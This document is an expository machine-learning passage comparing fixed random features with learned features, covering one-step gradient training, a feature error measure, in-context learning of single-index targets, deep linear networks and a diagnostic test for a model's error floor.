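| Target | Random features: $n$ and $p$ of order | Steps needed, few hidden units | Steps needed, $p$ of order $d$ |
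|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2$ | $d^2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $z_1+z_2z_3$ | $d^2$ | not learned | not learned |
| $z_1+z_1z_2+\mathrm{He}_3(z_2)z_3$ | $d^4$ | 3 | 2 |
| $z_1+z_2z_3+\mathrm{He}_3(z_2)z_3$ | $d^4$ | not learned | not learned |

The wide network needs one fewer step because its random features can fit any function that is linear in the unlearned directions, with coefficients that are arbitrary functions of the learned ones. In simulations with 256 input dimensions and a first-layer batch of 4 to 16 samples per dimension, one step greatly reduced the error on $z_1+z_1z_2$, but on $z_1+z_2z_3$ the error stayed at the level of random features.

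If training misses a direction, the result is again a fixed map with missing features. Dandi and colleagues prove that the error of a network with few hidden units is at least the target's conditional variance given the learned projections, averaged over their values. For $z_1+z_2z_3$ this bound is 1, half of the target's variance.

A small change to the target can determine whether the second step learns a missing direction. Both $z_1+z_2+z_1^2-z_2^2$ and $z_1+z_2+z_1^2+z_2^2$ have the linear direction $z_1+z_2$. With the minus sign, the quadratic part is $(z_1+z_2)(z_1-z_2)$, which is linear in the unlearned direction $z_1-z_2$, so the second step learns it. With the plus sign, the unlearned direction enters only through its square, and the model cannot fit a third of the target's variance.

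### A score for a learned feature map

Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, propose a "feature error measure" that scores a feature map at any moment of training. For a map with uncorrelated functions $e_j$ and weights $\mu_j$, and a target with coefficients $c_j=\mathbb{E}fe_j$, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}(f-Pf)^2+\epsilon^2\cdot\#\{j:\mu_j\ge\delta\}+\sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\delta}c_j^2 ,$$

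where $Pf$ is the best approximation of $f$ by the map's functions and $\epsilon^2$ is about $1/n$. The threshold $\delta$ plays the part of a ridge penalty or a stopping time. The three terms are the irreducible bias, the variance from estimating the functions above the threshold, and the signal lost below it. Choosing the best $\delta$ gives each map a single score.

Li and Lin apply the measure to a linear target in which only $s$ of $d$ coefficients are nonzero. Training adjusts one weight per input coordinate, and the score falls steadily from about $d/n$, or the target's variance if that is smaller, to about $s/n$. With 10,000 coordinates, 2,000 samples and 10 nonzero coefficients, the score would end near 0.005. But the irreducible bias does not change, because training only reweights the functions the model started with.

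In their single-index model, the functions themselves change. The map consists of all Hermite polynomials of one trainable projection $w^\top x$, so its irreducible bias is the quantity in the third column of the earlier table. Training first picks up the lowest-degree part of $g$ while $w$ barely moves, then turns $w$ toward $\theta_*$, and finally refines it exponentially fast. Their proof requires more than $d^{2k}$ samples when the lowest degree is $k$. This is far more than the one-step results need and is probably a limitation of the proof. The measure also requires the true target, so it is useful in theory and simulation but cannot score a map on real data.

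### Finding the direction from a prompt

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares fixed and learned features in a model that must find a new direction for every task. In-context learning means a trained model infers a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Each prompt contains examples $(x_i,y_i)$ from one single-index target, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict.

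Both models use one layer of attention, the component of language models that combines information from different positions in the input. The kernel learner first applies a fixed map that computes all linear and quadratic functions of each $x_i$. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs. This amounts to projecting the new input onto a trained linear transformation of $v$, the average of $y_ix_i$ that also drives the gradient step. The feature learner then applies a trained curve to the result.

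The experiments used 32 input dimensions, 24 training tasks and 1,024 examples per prompt. The target had variance 1, with three quarters from its linear part and one quarter from its quadratic part. Each setting had one training run.

| Training prompts | Test tasks | Feature learner's error | Kernel learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | seen in training | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.421 | 0.675 |
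| 1,200,000 | seen in training | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.354 | 0.657 |

The kernel learner's map contains the target, so none of its error is irreducible bias. It needs more data than the feature learner because it has $559^2$ (about 312,000) attention weights to fit, compared with 1,024. Its poor results on new tasks also reflect the small number of training tasks. The 24 task directions span at most 24 dimensions, out of 32 for the feature learner and 559 for the kernel learner.

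Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training prompts and tasks, the kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ examples per prompt to recover the degree-$k$ part, while on the order of $d$ examples are enough for the feature learner to recover every degree. With four examples per dimension, their formulas give an error of 0.30 for the feature learner and 0.44 for the kernel learner.

Fixed features also have advantages. With few tasks and many prompts, the kernel learner fits the training tasks more accurately than the feature learner. It also always improves when test prompts get longer, while the feature learner can get worse because its curve suits the prompt length used in training.

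### When fixed features do as well

A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so its output is a linear function of the input at any depth. Training cannot add missing functions to it, which isolates the effect of reweighting. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what one gradient step does to the similarity matrix $K$ of the training points in layer $\ell$ of a very wide network:

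$$K\;\to\;K+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;K\,y\,y^\top K .$$

The added term has a single direction, determined by the labels $y$. It grows with the step size $\eta$ and with depth, by factors of 1, 5, 14 and 30 in the first four layers. Ridge regression on the new features gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The step therefore undoes part of the ridge penalty's shrinkage, much as a negative penalty does, but it also amplifies the noise.

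Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that if the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty beats a well-tuned ridge fit on the original inputs. The step helps if the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the target lies partly along it. With one sample per five dimensions and 11 times as much variance along that direction as along the others, they prove that it helps when the target's squared coefficient along that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. Simulations with 1,000 samples in 5,000 dimensions matched the formulas.

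Training can also learn the wrong features. Consider the target $0.1z_1+(z_2^2-1)/\sqrt2$, in which $z_1$ supplies 1% of the variance. The vector $v$ responds only to the linear part. With ten samples per dimension, its squared overlap with $z_1$ is 0.09, so the step mostly turns the features toward sampling noise. With 1,000 samples per dimension, the overlap is 0.91, and the features line up with $z_1$ rather than with $z_2$, which supplies the other 99% of the variance.

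Dandi and colleagues tested a fix on a similar problem with $d = 512$ input dimensions. They estimated the target's linear part and subtracted it from the labels before taking the gradient step. With about $d^2$ samples, the network reached a lower error than a quadratic kernel. But this fix requires knowing that the linear part interferes with learning the other features.

Evidence from practical networks is mixed. Worschech and Rosenow cite 2019 studies in which networks with nearly frozen features predicted well on some datasets, and a 2022 study by Samarin and colleagues in which full training performed better. The one-step theorems don't cover the common practice of training both layers on the same data, because Ba, Cui, Dandi and their colleagues all fit the second layer on data that was not used to train the first. If the data were reused, the second layer could then rely on directions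 that the first layer had fitted to noise.

### A test that varies one thing at a time

To find out why a random feature model's error has stopped falling, one can change the sample size $n$, the number of features $p$ and the feature map separately. Each change should be large, at least tenfold for $n$ and $p$. The ridge penalty needs retuning after each change, because otherwise the peak in error at $p=n$ can hide the effect. The error on held-out labels then shows the following patterns.

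| Main cause of the error | More samples | More random features | A different feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | falls | little change | may fall |
| Too few random features | little change | falls | may fall |
| Features of the wrong type | little change | little change | falls |
| Label noise | little change | little change | little change |

Suppose the target is again $x_1+\tfrac12(x_1^2-1)$, in 1,000 dimensions, with label noise of variance 0.25. By Mei and Montanari's formula, the error on noisy labels levels off at 0.79 with 10,000 ReLU features and at 0.77 with 20,000 as $n$ grows. These errors point to a floor of about 0.75, which could be mistaken for label noise. But a model that takes one gradient step on 40,000 samples and then fits a curve to the learned projection can reach about 0.33. Noise can't account for the difference, so at least 0.44 of the error with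 20,000 random features came from missing part of the target.

ReLU features are in principle a suitable type for this target, since about 500,000 of them would start to capture the quadratic part. The table's second and third rows differ only in how far it is practical to raise $p$.

If none of the feature maps tried lowers the error, noise is the most likely cause, but the maps may all lack the same feature. Collecting several labels for the same input can distinguish these two causes, unless the inputs lack a relevant variable.

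The maps being compared must also differ in a relevant way, such as which input directions they favour. Spigler and colleagues' Gaussian and Laplace kernels favour no input direction, and they learned CIFAR-10 at nearly the same rate. Trained maps give a more informative comparison, but one is not enough. In Loureiro and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers, untrained layers did better than briefly trained ones. Comparing random features only with the briefly trained layers would have led to the wrong conclusion that the random features were not limiting performance.
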